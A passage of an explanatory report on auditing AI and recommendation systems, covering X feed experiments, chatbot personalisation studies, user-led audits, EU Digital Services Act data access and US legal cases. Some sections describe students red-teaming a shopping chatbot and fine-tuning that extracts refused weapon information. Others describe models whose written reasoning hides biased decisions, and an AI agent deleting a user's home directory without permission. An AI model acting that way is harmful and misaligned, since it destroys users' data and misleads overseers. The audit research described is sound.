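The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and both come close to zero. But the two experiments found effects of similar size in opposite directions, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for either result alone. Most participants did not notice that the extension had changed anything, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

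Piccardi and colleagues equate two degrees with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The comparison helps readers judge the size of the change, but it could mislead them into thinking that a week of gentler posts reverses three years of rising hostility. The researchers didn't measure whether the change lasted, and the effects on anger and sadness were no longer significant in the final survey. Participants had to use X on a computer and have at least 5% political content in their feeds, a requirement that excluded about a quarter of those screened.

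### Test accounts and real users compared

Two of these studies allow a direct comparison with test accounts, because Morosini and colleagues also compared X's two feeds, using accounts run by a language model.

| Share of posts, chronological → algorithmic | Test accounts, November 2024 | Real users, summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% → 43.4% | 46.5% → 50.2% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% → 18.4% | 14.6% → 17.1% |
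| Left-leaning | 6.5% → 6.1% | 32.0% → 33.0% |

Both methods showed that the algorithm added right-leaning posts and hardly changed the share of left-leaning ones. Twitter's own experiment had a similar result in 2020, before Musk bought the company. Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence than any one of them provides, because the unusual behavior of test accounts can't explain a result that also appears among real users.

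Real users saw five times as much left-leaning content as the test accounts did. The studies used different classifiers and took place more than a year apart, and the test accounts ran just after Trump's election victory, which may explain some of the gap. But the gap is also a reason to be wary of using test accounts to estimate how much of something the public sees. They seem better suited to measuring the difference between two feeds.

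Test accounts could also have missed what may be the main way the feed changes people's opinions. Gauthier and colleagues' participants began following activists and kept seeing their posts. Morosini and colleagues' accounts almost never followed anyone, so their feeds had little chance of changing in this way.

Measuring what a feed shows people is a poor way to predict how it affects their attitudes. The test accounts received more toxic and polarising posts on the algorithmic feed, but real users who switched to it showed no increase in hostility to the other side over seven weeks. Piccardi and colleagues did find that hostile posts affect people's feelings, perhaps because they changed exposure by much more. Switching feeds raised the share of toxic posts seen by test accounts by about 1.5 percentage points, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts from feeds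 where such posts had made up about a tenth of the content. This comparison is rough because the two teams defined such posts differently.

*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes a study in which users spent a week on each of X's two feeds. Switching feeds affected how they used the platform more than it affected what they thought of it or of the news they found there.

### Five days of advice from a chatbot

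Researchers have begun to run similar experiments with chatbots. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers work for Google DeepMind and set up the chatbots themselves, so this was not an outside audit either. They tested personalisation, which outside auditors can seldom switch on and off for real users.

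The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots. The first kept no information between sessions, the second received a summary of the participant's earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a long questionnaire that all participants had filled in beforehand. Participants answered questions about the chatbot after each session and completed another survey after the last one.

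Over the five days, people's views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. Personalisation instead affected how much people told the chatbot about themselves and how receptive they were to its advice. These effects depended on whether the chatbot drew on past conversations or on the questionnaire. Seeking advice from a chatbot could also affect how willing people said they were to seek it from other people.

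The evidence that repeated use has an effect is weaker than the evidence that personalisation does. The researchers randomly assigned people to different chatbots, but everyone talked to one for five days. No comparison group had only one conversation or none, so the changes over time could partly reflect answering the same questions every day. People who missed a session also had to leave the study, so those who remained may have been the ones who liked the chatbot.

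Akbulut and colleagues could have missed a small effect of personalisation, because they designed the study to detect differences of 0.30 standard deviations, more than twice the size of the shift that Gauthier and colleagues found on X. An effect as small as that shift could still matter in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### Consent and the risk of causing harm

An auditor who suspects that a system harms people should take precautions before asking them to use it more. Akbulut and colleagues had approval from an internal ethics board. After the study, they told participants which chatbot they had used and why, and let them have their data deleted. In a pilot with 119 people, the researchers had noticed the chatbot escalating the emotional content of conversations, so they changed its instructions for the main study. This protected participants but removed a behaviour that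 researchers studying emotional effects might have wanted to measure. A commercial chatbot that escalates conversations in the same way could affect its users in ways this experiment would not show.

Consent is also harder to obtain when full information would spoil the result. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study agreed to take part and knowingly installed the software, but the researchers gave them only essential information about its purpose. Some then saw extra hostile posts for a week and reported feeling angrier and sadder while using X. Removing hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding them, so an auditor could learn much the same thing from removal alone, without making anyone's feed worse.

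Gauthier and colleagues had approval from a university ethics committee and used only the two feeds that X already offers everyone, but this did not make the experiment harmless. By their own account, the algorithm led some participants to follow activists they would not otherwise have followed, and going back to the chronological feed does not undo that, so the effects can remain after a participant leaves the study.

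Short experiments limit both the risk to participants and what auditors can learn. Lam and colleagues changed the advertisements participants saw for one week, and they recommend at least four weeks for future studies. Even seven weeks is brief compared with the years people spend on a platform. A longer study would lose more participants and, if the suspected harm were real, expose those who remained to more of it.

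Some harms cannot be studied by experiment. No ethics committee would let researchers publish sexualised pictures of people without their permission to measure the effects, so the evidence has to come from people to whom this has already happened.

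## Asking affected people what counts as harm

People harmed by an AI system can tell auditors what happened to them. They can also help decide, before an audit starts, what it should measure, because the definition of harm can change the result. Amsterdam's welfare model, for instance, appeared to treat non-Dutch applicants worse if the harm was a needless investigation, but Dutch applicants worse if it was an unreliable flag. The choice of groups to compare also matters, and the city had overlooked parents.

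### A matrix of groups and concerns

Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithm-auditing firms, decides what counts as harm using a table called the Ethical Matrix, which she adapted from bioethics. In *Algorithmic Stakeholders*, she explains that each affected group gets a row and each concern a column. Members of a group who have a concern of their own, such as older job applicants worried about ageism, get a separate row. The auditor finds the concerns by asking people from each group how the system could fail or benefit them. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, O'Neil and colleagues recommend examining one use of a system at a time, because the same model can hurt different people in different settings.

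In a statement to the US Senate, O'Neil gave the example of a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity. The charity took the chatbot offline in 2023 after it gave users advice on losing weight. Such advice is common on health websites, but it can be dangerous for someone with anorexia. An auditor who checked only whether the chatbot's statements were true might have passed it.

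A matrix for this chatbot might look like the one below, where "high", "medium" and "low" replace the colours O'Neil uses to rank concerns. The entries are illustrative guesses. A real matrix would require interviews with people from each group, as O'Neil and colleagues point out in MIT Sloan Management Review.

| Group | Advice to diet | No human reply in a crisis | Leaked conversations | Cost of the service |
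|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with an eating disorder | High | High | High | Low |
| Relatives seeking advice | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| The charity | High | Medium | High | High |

The auditor then turns the most serious entries into measurements. The slides in the California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025) list the decisions this involves, including what data the auditor needs, who will do the measuring and what result is acceptable. For the first column, patients and clinicians could help write test conversations, and the auditor could count the replies that recommend eating less. For the second, the auditor would need data that only the charity would have on how long people in crisis waited for a human reply.

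According to an OECD note on the method, it works well for something as narrow as a hiring algorithm, but ChatGPT and Facebook's news feed are too broad to audit comprehensively. For these, the note recommends taking one high-risk pairing at a time, such as teenagers and disordered eating. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT on teenage accounts came close to this. The matrix also depends on whom the auditor invites, since it will have no row for a group that nobody thinks of.

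### A scorecard for police cameras

People scanned by police cameras do not use the software and may not know that it has scanned them. Radiya-Dixit's audit of police facial recognition used legal and ethical requirements compiled from existing literature and from feedback by academics, government, civil society groups and police organisations (Radiya-Dixit and Neff, 2023). The resulting *Audit Scorecard* (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, 2022) covers live cameras, searches of stored images and officers' phones in England and Wales. Regulators or campaign groups can complete it themselves.

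Radiya-Dixit scored three police trials of facial recognition. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police each ran a trial of live facial recognition, and South Wales Police also ran one on officers' mobile phones. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged the South Wales live trial, and the Court of Appeal ruled it unlawful in 2020.

All three fell short, but a force can fail for lack of independent oversight without having wrongly stopped anyone, so the result doesn't show how many people were harmed. It does show a lack of protections that could have prevented wrongful stops or made them easier to challenge. Consulting organisations is easier than finding people whom the police stopped after a false match. Campaign groups may represent those people well, but they may also have their own priorities.

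### Students and an image generator

In some audits, users themselves look for faults. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated images. The reviewers noticed that the images mostly showed disabled people as lonely, sad and in wheelchairs, stereotypes that expert audits had missed.

Deng and colleagues built a website to help users carry out such audits, and 45 students at an American university used it to test Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Each student worked alone for 40 minutes and could view the results of two prompts side by side. In each report, they described what they saw, why it might be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like. They submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared different prompts.

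One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they compared them with those for "Indian people", which were much higher in quality. This comparison is a matched-input test on a handful of images, so the difference could be due to chance. An auditor could check by generating several hundred images from each prompt and having people rate the quality of each image without knowing which prompt produced it.

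Most of the students reported familiar problems. Race and gender made up 69% of the labels they used for affected groups, and stereotyping made up more than half of their labels for types of harm. Students who looked at more of the sample reports on the site found problems at a higher rate, but they often submitted close variations on the samples. One student viewed an example about "unprofessional hairstyles" and then reported a problem with "unprofessional head-shots".

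Ten industry practitioners reviewed the results and found them useful. But Deng and colleagues did not have experts audit the same model, so the study can't show how many of the 164 reports experts would have missed.

### A search engine with a planted fault

In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) built the system they studied and planted a fault in it, so they could measure what users missed. Their study was therefore not an outside audit of a deployed product. They paid 21 people £40 each to attend one of three two-and-a-half-hour workshops. The participants searched Wikipedia articles with a simple keyword system and with a newer one that uses a language model to rank results by meaning.

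For the query "famous doctor", the keyword system scored 0.09 on a standard measure of relevance and the newer system scored 1, the maximum. Participants also preferred the newer system, but noticed that its results were mostly European men. One note read, "All dead? All men?" The relevance score could not reveal this imbalance, but experts have other measures that could, such as how much exposure a ranking gives to different groups.

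Participants also wanted to know where the articles came from and how to report a bad result. When the researchers added filters and a button that balanced the results, one participant compared this to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". Balancing the ranking can't help if the collection contains few articles about women doctors.

For the last task, the researchers inserted the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" into the title and summary of a woman's biography. This moved the biography from 17th place into the top five results for "Tylenol", a painkiller. The participants accepted the ranking as genuine, even though they were there to audit it, and became suspicious only after the organisers repeatedly prompted them to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues think participants were less watchful because the newer system had performed well earlier. Users may therefore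 be good at noticing who is missing from the results but still overlook a convincing error.

### AI agents that help the auditors

A lack of time and ideas also limits what volunteers find. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) gave auditors three AI agents. One suggested messages to send, one flagged possible failures and one drafted the report. In the study, 71 students tried to make a shopping chatbot misbehave, for 12 minutes with the agents and 12 minutes without them. About half used the agents first.

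With the agents, the average success rate per student rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, though 35 students had no success with or without them. The students also tried more kinds of attack, 3.3 on average compared with 2.5. They covered about the same number of failure types (2.6 compared with 2.4), out of eight that the researchers had listed from earlier work. The agents therefore helped students find known kinds of failure, but the results provide little evidence about harms that experts had overlooked.

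The students also left much of the judgement to the software. The second agent flagged 275 of 310 exchanges as failures, but only 51 attacks counted as successful, so at least 224 of the flagged exchanges did not contain the failure the student was trying to provoke, although some may have contained another. Even so, the students chose the same type of failure as the agent for 264 of the 275. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits. One student said, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". An agent that gives its judgement first can defeat the purpose of involving users if that purpose is to learn what they consider harmful.

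### Three assumptions about harm

Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that most audits start from a mistaken idea of harm. She is concerned with "experiential harms", which users can recognise themselves and report feeling bad about. In her view, audits wrongly assume that:

1. Auditors can specify harm outside real use, for example with invented prompts and a chatbot that has no memory.
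2. Members of a group, such as women or Black users, experience the same output in the same way.
3. Harm is static, so a reply that someone welcomes today will still be welcome next year.

For example, a chatbot might keep recommending dishes from a user's culture. One user may find this thoughtful and another from the same culture may find it demeaning. The first may come to agree with the second after learning more about stereotypes. A test that checked only for slurs would not flag these recommendations.

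Cha also argues that a chatbot could not solve the problem by learning what upsets each user, because people whose views differ from its defaults would have to correct it more often and reveal more about themselves in the process. She proposes instead letting users mark a reply as harmful during a conversation and, if they wish, explain why. They could also see other people's descriptions of harm and adopt, change or reject them.

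### Which harms fit the argument

The first assumption involves two problems. One is that a chatbot's behaviour changes as it learns about a user. Auditors can study this with accounts that have a history, or by collecting real conversations, without changing their definition of harm. The other is that people interpret the same reply differently, which test accounts cannot resolve. Cha cites suicides and AI-generated sexual images of children as harms that standard tests may miss, but these illustrate only the first problem. Nobody needs to ask users whether such images are harmful, and outside auditors used a definition they had fixed in advance to count the ones Grok generated.

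Missed crisis referrals don't fit the argument well either. The psychiatrists who set the standard for the ChatGPT tests could be wrong, but a teenager's satisfaction with the conversation would be a poor substitute for their judgement. Someone who wants to hide an eating disorder may prefer a chatbot that never mentions a doctor.

Wrongful denials are a still clearer exception. Candidates can't tell when TalentClue leaves them off a list in Barcelona, and patients couldn't tell that the American hospital software had underestimated their illness. They could not report the harm, but researchers could find a disparity by comparing records. Cha sets aside "non-negotiable harms" on which people broadly agree, and wrongful denials probably belong with them, although her examples are all of offensive or abusive content. Her argument therefore supports adding users' reports to other audits, but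 it doesn't justify replacing tests for harms that users can't see.

Affected people can still describe what the records leave out. A count of wrongly flagged welfare recipients doesn't show what an investigation is like. People who had been investigated in Rotterdam told journalists about inspectors counting toothbrushes.

The second assumption is a problem for only some measurements. An auditor can compare how often a model wrongly flags members of two groups without assuming that a flag harms every member equally. But suppose 100 people from one group rate a chatbot's recommendations from 1 (demeaning) to 5 (thoughtful), and 75 give a 5 while 25 give a 1. The average is 4, which looks good even though a quarter of them found the recommendations demeaning.

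There is good evidence that the list of harms changes over time. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to select 575,000 posts about AI harms from the discussion site Reddit, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They grouped the complaints into categories and compared these with an expert list of 24 AI risks. The categories fully covered 13 of the risks, partly covered eight and left out three, including the concentration of power, which individuals are less likely to notice in daily use. The posts also described harms missing from the expert list, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion and extra work caused by adopting AI too early.

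Complaints about AI agents acting without permission rose steeply in early 2026, as such agents came into wider use. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. This is a change in what the products do, unlike the change in interpretation that Cha describes. Repeating an audit with an updated list of harms would deal with changes in the products. The posts are also noisy. Of 50 software-selected posts that were checked, 15 were not about AI harm, and the most common category overall was general frustration.

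### Who does the work and who gets heard

Much of the time people spend looking for harm doesn't produce a report. WeAudit's users tried about five sets of prompts for every report they submitted. One practitioner thought it would be unfair to pay only for reports, but worried that people paid for exploring might just pretend to explore. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the tech industry, argues more generally that audits put the main burden of accountability on those with the fewest resources. When people offended by a product report its problems for free, the company benefits from their work but has no obligation to act on the reports.

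Deng and colleagues recruited students partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an untried tool, but this meant the study included fewer of the people whose knowledge such audits are supposed to draw on. Rezk and colleagues recruited through their university, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. None of these groups can show how common a harm is among the public.

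Participants also disagree. When one student using WeAudit reported a problem with the images for "angry person" and "angry women", another pointed out that the men and women had very similar expressions. Deng and colleagues paid 84 other people to review the reports, and on average about 80% of reviewers understood why the author considered the output harmful. A majority vote would have discarded a few reports that the researchers all understood but most reviewers did not, possibly because the author belonged to a group with few members among the reviewers.

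An auditor can keep such disagreements visible by reporting the result under each definition. For ChatGPT's crisis replies, an auditor could publish one failure rate that counts "talk to a parent" as a referral and another that doesn't. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar when there is no agreed correct answer. It studies motion-capture systems, which estimate the length of a person's bones from the surface of the body. A tape measure can't reach the bone either, so the paper advises treating each measurement as provisionally true and examining what follows.

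Reports from users usually lack a comparison group, too. Many delivery drivers complain on Reddit that the apps' algorithms pay them unfairly. Suppose 60 of 80 complaints about one app come from drivers over 50. If three-quarters of its drivers are over 50, the complaints provide no evidence of a disparity by age. To find one, an auditor would need to know what drivers of different ages earned for similar work.

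### Whom companies consult

Many AI developers ask people outside the company for their views, but they seldom ask people who are affected by a system but don't use it. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems. Most came from a paid survey site, so the results may not be typical of the industry.

| Group | Say their system affects this group | Involved this group |
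|---|---|---|
| Affected people who are not users | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

By contrast, 58% had involved typical users. The figures imply that at most about a third of respondents who knew their system affected non-users had consulted any non-users, and at most one in seven of those who knew it affected the public had consulted the public. Respondents who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group.

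The consultation also tended to come late. The most common methods were prototype and usability tests, usually run after the company had decided what the system was for. None of the ten practitioners Kallina and colleagues interviewed had worked out a system's objectives together with its users or other affected people. One described pressure from management to "try and get the answers that we want".

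## What auditors are allowed to see

Companies decide whom to consult about an AI system, and usually also how much of it an outsider can examine. Auditors have four main kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can examine | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box access) | Replies to inputs that the auditor chooses | Differences between matched inputs, and examples of failure |
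| Internal records | Scores, logs, past decisions and the company's own experiments | How often something happens to real people, and sometimes what happened next |
| Model internals | The trained model's weights (the numbers it calculates with) and the steps behind each output | Some of the reasons for an output, and faults that queries would miss |
| Staff and documents | Training data, design decisions, internal test results and interviews | What the company knew, and where to look for faults |

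Auditors can have one kind of access without the others. The journalists who examined Rotterdam's fraud model had the model but not the outcomes, while the COMPAS reporters had the outcomes but not the software.

### The case for looking inside

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for giving auditors more access. An auditor who can only send queries has to find failures by trial and error, among more possible inputs than anyone could try. With access to the model's weights, the auditor can calculate how a small change to the input would shift the output, and use this to search for an input that makes the model fail.

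The auditor can also train the model a little further. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, but explains it after brief training on unrelated material. The information was already in the model, and anyone able to modify the model could extract it.

Auditors also can't tell from queries alone which part of a product produced a response. When a chatbot declines a request, the model may have refused or a filter may have blocked its answer. Asking the chatbot why doesn't settle this, because a model's account of its reasoning can be wrong or incomplete. In Karvonen and Marks' hiring tests, for example, the models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias in their decisions.

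Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests, partly to help them decide which tests to run. Companies worry that outsiders could leak the weights. The paper suggests that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that doesn't expose the weights, or work in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement. It also recommends that every audit report state what access the auditors had.

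The argument for giving auditors access to the weights is strongest when they are looking for faults in the model itself. Evidence of harm more often comes from records, since a hiring model's weights don't show who was hired. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the American hospital software by comparing its scores with patients' health, which required no access to the weights.

### Access by permission

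A company that grants access can choose the auditor, set the terms and later withdraw access. Twitter withdrew its free API for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

For a set of studies of the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics design experiments on Facebook and Instagram while its own staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, judged the research rigorous. But in *Independence by permission* (2023) he concluded that the project should not be a model for later collaborations, partly because the academics relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed.

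Data from a company can also be wrong in ways that are hard to detect from outside. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a data set it had given researchers left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not infer. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published, and without that report the error might have stayed hidden.

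Auditors who rely on test accounts and queries see less than auditors a company lets in, but the company doesn't choose who they are or what they ask. A legal right to data could reduce this trade-off, because a company would have to admit auditors it had not picked.

### Two routes under EU law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act creates such a right. It covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the European Commission designates as very large online platforms or search engines. The research must concern "systemic risks", which include illegal content and threats to elections, fundamental rights, public health and minors. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two routes:

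| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What is publicly accessible on the service | Non-public data |
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers at a research organisation, once a regulator has vetted them |
| Who decides | The company | The regulator in the country where the company is established |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days, which the regulator can extend |

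On both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what they need. Vetted researchers must also publish their results free of charge. A newsroom such as ProPublica would probably not qualify for vetting, since research is not its main purpose.

Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers can apply for data access through their own country's coordinator, but it only gives an opinion. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides on applications involving companies established in Ireland, which include most of the large platforms, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

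If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data, and the company has 15 days to ask for changes. Under the text of the law in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, the company can ask only if it doesn't have the data or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. For sensitive material, the regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment and not take the data out of it.

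The law doesn't define "data", and companies have argued for narrow readings. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, found that Amazon and Booking.com wanted the term to cover only raw quantitative data sets, while Meta insisted that companies should not have to create new data. Companies must publish catalogues of what researchers can request, but these vary widely. Zalando, an online clothes shop, lists experiments and documents on content moderation, whereas Meta and Google link mostly to existing data sets and APIs.

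### Applications since October 2025

The vetted route opened on 29 October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Four months later, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that none had been approved, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

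One refusal is public because the applicants wrote about it. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an application by a team from two Dutch universities to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team asked for public posts that TikTok's research API did not reliably supply, and for non-public material such as user reports and internal moderation guidelines. They applied as soon as the portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused them on 19 February 2026.

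The application failed five of the seven conditions. The team worked full-time at universities but had not proved that they were eligible researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. The regulator also found too little information on their commercial independence, data security, choice of data and publication plans.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had prepared the request like a grant application, although it was a legal procedure whose outcome could be challenged in court, and they had applied before the regulators published their guidance. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officers from the start. This is sensible but favours large universities over small research groups.

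*Regulating pressing systemic risks* describes 27 requests for data across all the EU member states in 2024, before the detailed rules existed. None produced meaningful data, and one authority rejected requests that were not in its national language. By September 2026, the law had given the choice of auditor to a regulator instead of the company, but vetted researchers had still not obtained any non-public data.

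### How many people still click

AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit research and campaign group, applied in the first week. Its target was AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the summary. The group fears that news sites will lose the traffic they depend on. The Act lists harm to media pluralism as a systemic risk.

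Only Google can count clicks across all its users, but outsiders can check what its AI Overviews say. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch ran its own searches and got several Overviews that named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor, months after he had left office.

Even Google's totals could mislead. Someone who asks when the clocks change may not click on anything, with or without a summary. If Google shows Overviews mostly for questions like that, comparing searches that have an Overview with those that don't would exaggerate how much Overviews reduce clicks. Results from any experiment in which Google withheld Overviews from randomly chosen users would be better evidence. According to Annabell, the detailed rules on Article 40(4) list such experiments among the kinds of data researchers might request.

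AlgorithmWatch sent its request to the German regulator, but the Irish regulator has to decide because Google's EU headquarters is in Dublin. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access. This appears to be a mistake, since AlgorithmWatch describes only a request, and Weller said two weeks later that no application had succeeded.

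According to Radsch's *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026), two academics outside Google, Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, estimated that AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by 40% and found no measurable improvement in how users rated their searches. Google's records could show whether the loss is similar across the EU and which kinds of site lose most.

The study came too late for an American case in which Judge Amit Mehta refused, in September 2025, to make Google let publishers opt out of its AI products. No publisher had testified, and he wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". Radsch still expects the study to help competition authorities in the EU, Britain, Brazil and India.

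### Public data and the fine against X

Companies decide on researchers' applications for public data, and researchers often complain about the terms. Democracy Reporting International (2025), a group that monitors elections and online debate, could not tell which LinkedIn tool approved researchers would get. The only public tool built to comply with regulation lets users download their own data, which is not what Article 40(12) requires. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also in breach.

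In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. One of the three breaches was restricting researchers' access to data. X's terms of service banned eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, for example by scraping, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The other two breaches concerned X's paid "verified" badges and its archive of advertisements. The Commission gave X 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing the archive and researchers' access.

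X asked the EU's General Court in February 2026 to annul the decision. A court challenge does not suspend a company's duties unless a judge orders a suspension. Amazon won such an order, which delayed its duty to publish information about advertisers, but the EU's highest court overturned it (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). If X loses, the case will establish that a ban on scraping can be unlawful when a company applies it to researchers who qualify under Article 40(12).

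Disputes over access continued after the fine. AlgorithmWatch says X blocked its research into non-consensual AI-generated sexual images, a problem it believes extends well beyond Grok.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has four months from notification, or until January 2027, to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Until then, researchers can't use Article 40 of the Act to demand data about ChatGPT.

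The Act has no category for chatbots. It defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT now automatically determines when a question needs a web search. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and OpenAI did not contest this, according to Olaizola Rosenblat's *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026). A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok.

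OpenAI reports 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, who are only part of ChatGPT's audience there. It is not settled whether the Act's strictest duties also cover conversations without a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that they do, because OpenAI must assess the risks of its service and "related systems", and the chat function could count as one. But designations don't always cover everything a product does. Snapchat's covers its social network but not its private messaging.

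Whether the duties extend to chat matters for audits like the Youth AI Safety Institute's, since ChatGPT can answer a teenager's message about self-harm without searching the web. If chat is covered, vetted researchers could ask how often a hotline appeared when a teenager needed one, which would help settle the Institute's dispute with OpenAI. If it isn't, OpenAI could argue that those conversations are outside the law.

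Auditors will probably learn less from public data about ChatGPT than they do about social media, because ChatGPT's conversations are private. Grok, by contrast, posted its altered photographs on X, where anyone could count them. Advertising may be an exception. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT across 31 markets a week before the designation, and it will have to publish an archive of them and undergo yearly audits by firms it selects. Advertisers tell OpenAI which topics or conversations suit their product. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the archive to include these instructions, though she expects OpenAI to resist. They would show whether a company had asked to appear beside conversations about health symptoms, for example.

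### Privacy law

Platforms have argued that researchers can't be trusted with sensitive data, although Weller pointed out that the same platforms regularly sell data to paying customers. The concern is still fair, because records of what people watched or asked a chatbot can reveal their health or politics. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, protects such information more strictly than other personal data, so vetted applicants need a data management plan, a privacy risk assessment and recognised security controls.

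The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* on 17 September 2026. The guidelines cover recommendation systems, advertising, minors and companies' risk assessments, but have no chapter on researchers' access under Article 40 of the DSA. Applicants still have to work out with their institution and the regulators how the GDPR applies to a particular request.

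Some of the guidance could help auditors indirectly. The EDPB says a company that identifies a systemic risk will probably also have to assess the risk's effect on data protection, which would give auditors another document to ask about. The EDPB also thinks a feed's choice of content might sometimes count as an automated "decision" about a person, notably when the consequences are serious. The GDPR restricts such decisions, so evidence from a feed audit might then support a privacy complaint.

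### Terms of service in American courts

The United States has no equivalent of Article 40, and the main legal question there has been whether auditors may use test accounts. Christian Sandvig, who had helped set out the five audit designs, sued the government in 2016 with three other academics and a media company. They argued that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exposed researchers to prosecution for breaking a website's terms of service.

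By 2020 the case, Sandvig v. Barr, concerned plans by two of the academics, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, to open fictitious accounts on hiring websites to test for discrimination. A federal judge in Washington held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act. Since the research was therefore not criminal, he dismissed the case as moot. He did not decide whether the constitutional right to free speech protects such tests, and his ruling doesn't bind other courts.

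Prosecution has since become less likely. The Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in Van Buren v. United States (2021), although it left open whether contract terms alone can put information off limits. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that breaking terms of service, for example by creating fictional accounts on hiring and housing websites, was not enough to justify charges. However, a later administration can withdraw that policy.

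Sandvig v. Barr concerned only criminal liability, so companies can still close auditors' accounts or sue them for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who used a browser extension to collect the political advertisements that volunteers saw. Facebook cited a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, which replied that the agreement did not rule out exceptions for good-faith research. A contract claim can also succeed where a computer-crime claim fails. In 2022 an appeals court found that hiQ, a data company, had probably not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, a lower court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

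X has sued two groups that published critical research. It accused one of them, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, of scraping posts in breach of X's terms, and sought millions of dollars for advertising it lost after the group's reports on hate speech. A California judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed.

The other suit was against Media Matters, a campaign group that had published screenshots of big brands' advertisements beside extremist posts. X complained that the group's testers had followed only extremist accounts and big brands, then refreshed the feed until such pairings appeared. In August 2024 a judge in Texas refused to dismiss the case. Auditors who publish screenshots obtained this way are safer if they also publish how they set up their accounts and how many attempts they made.

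### Safe-harbour proposals

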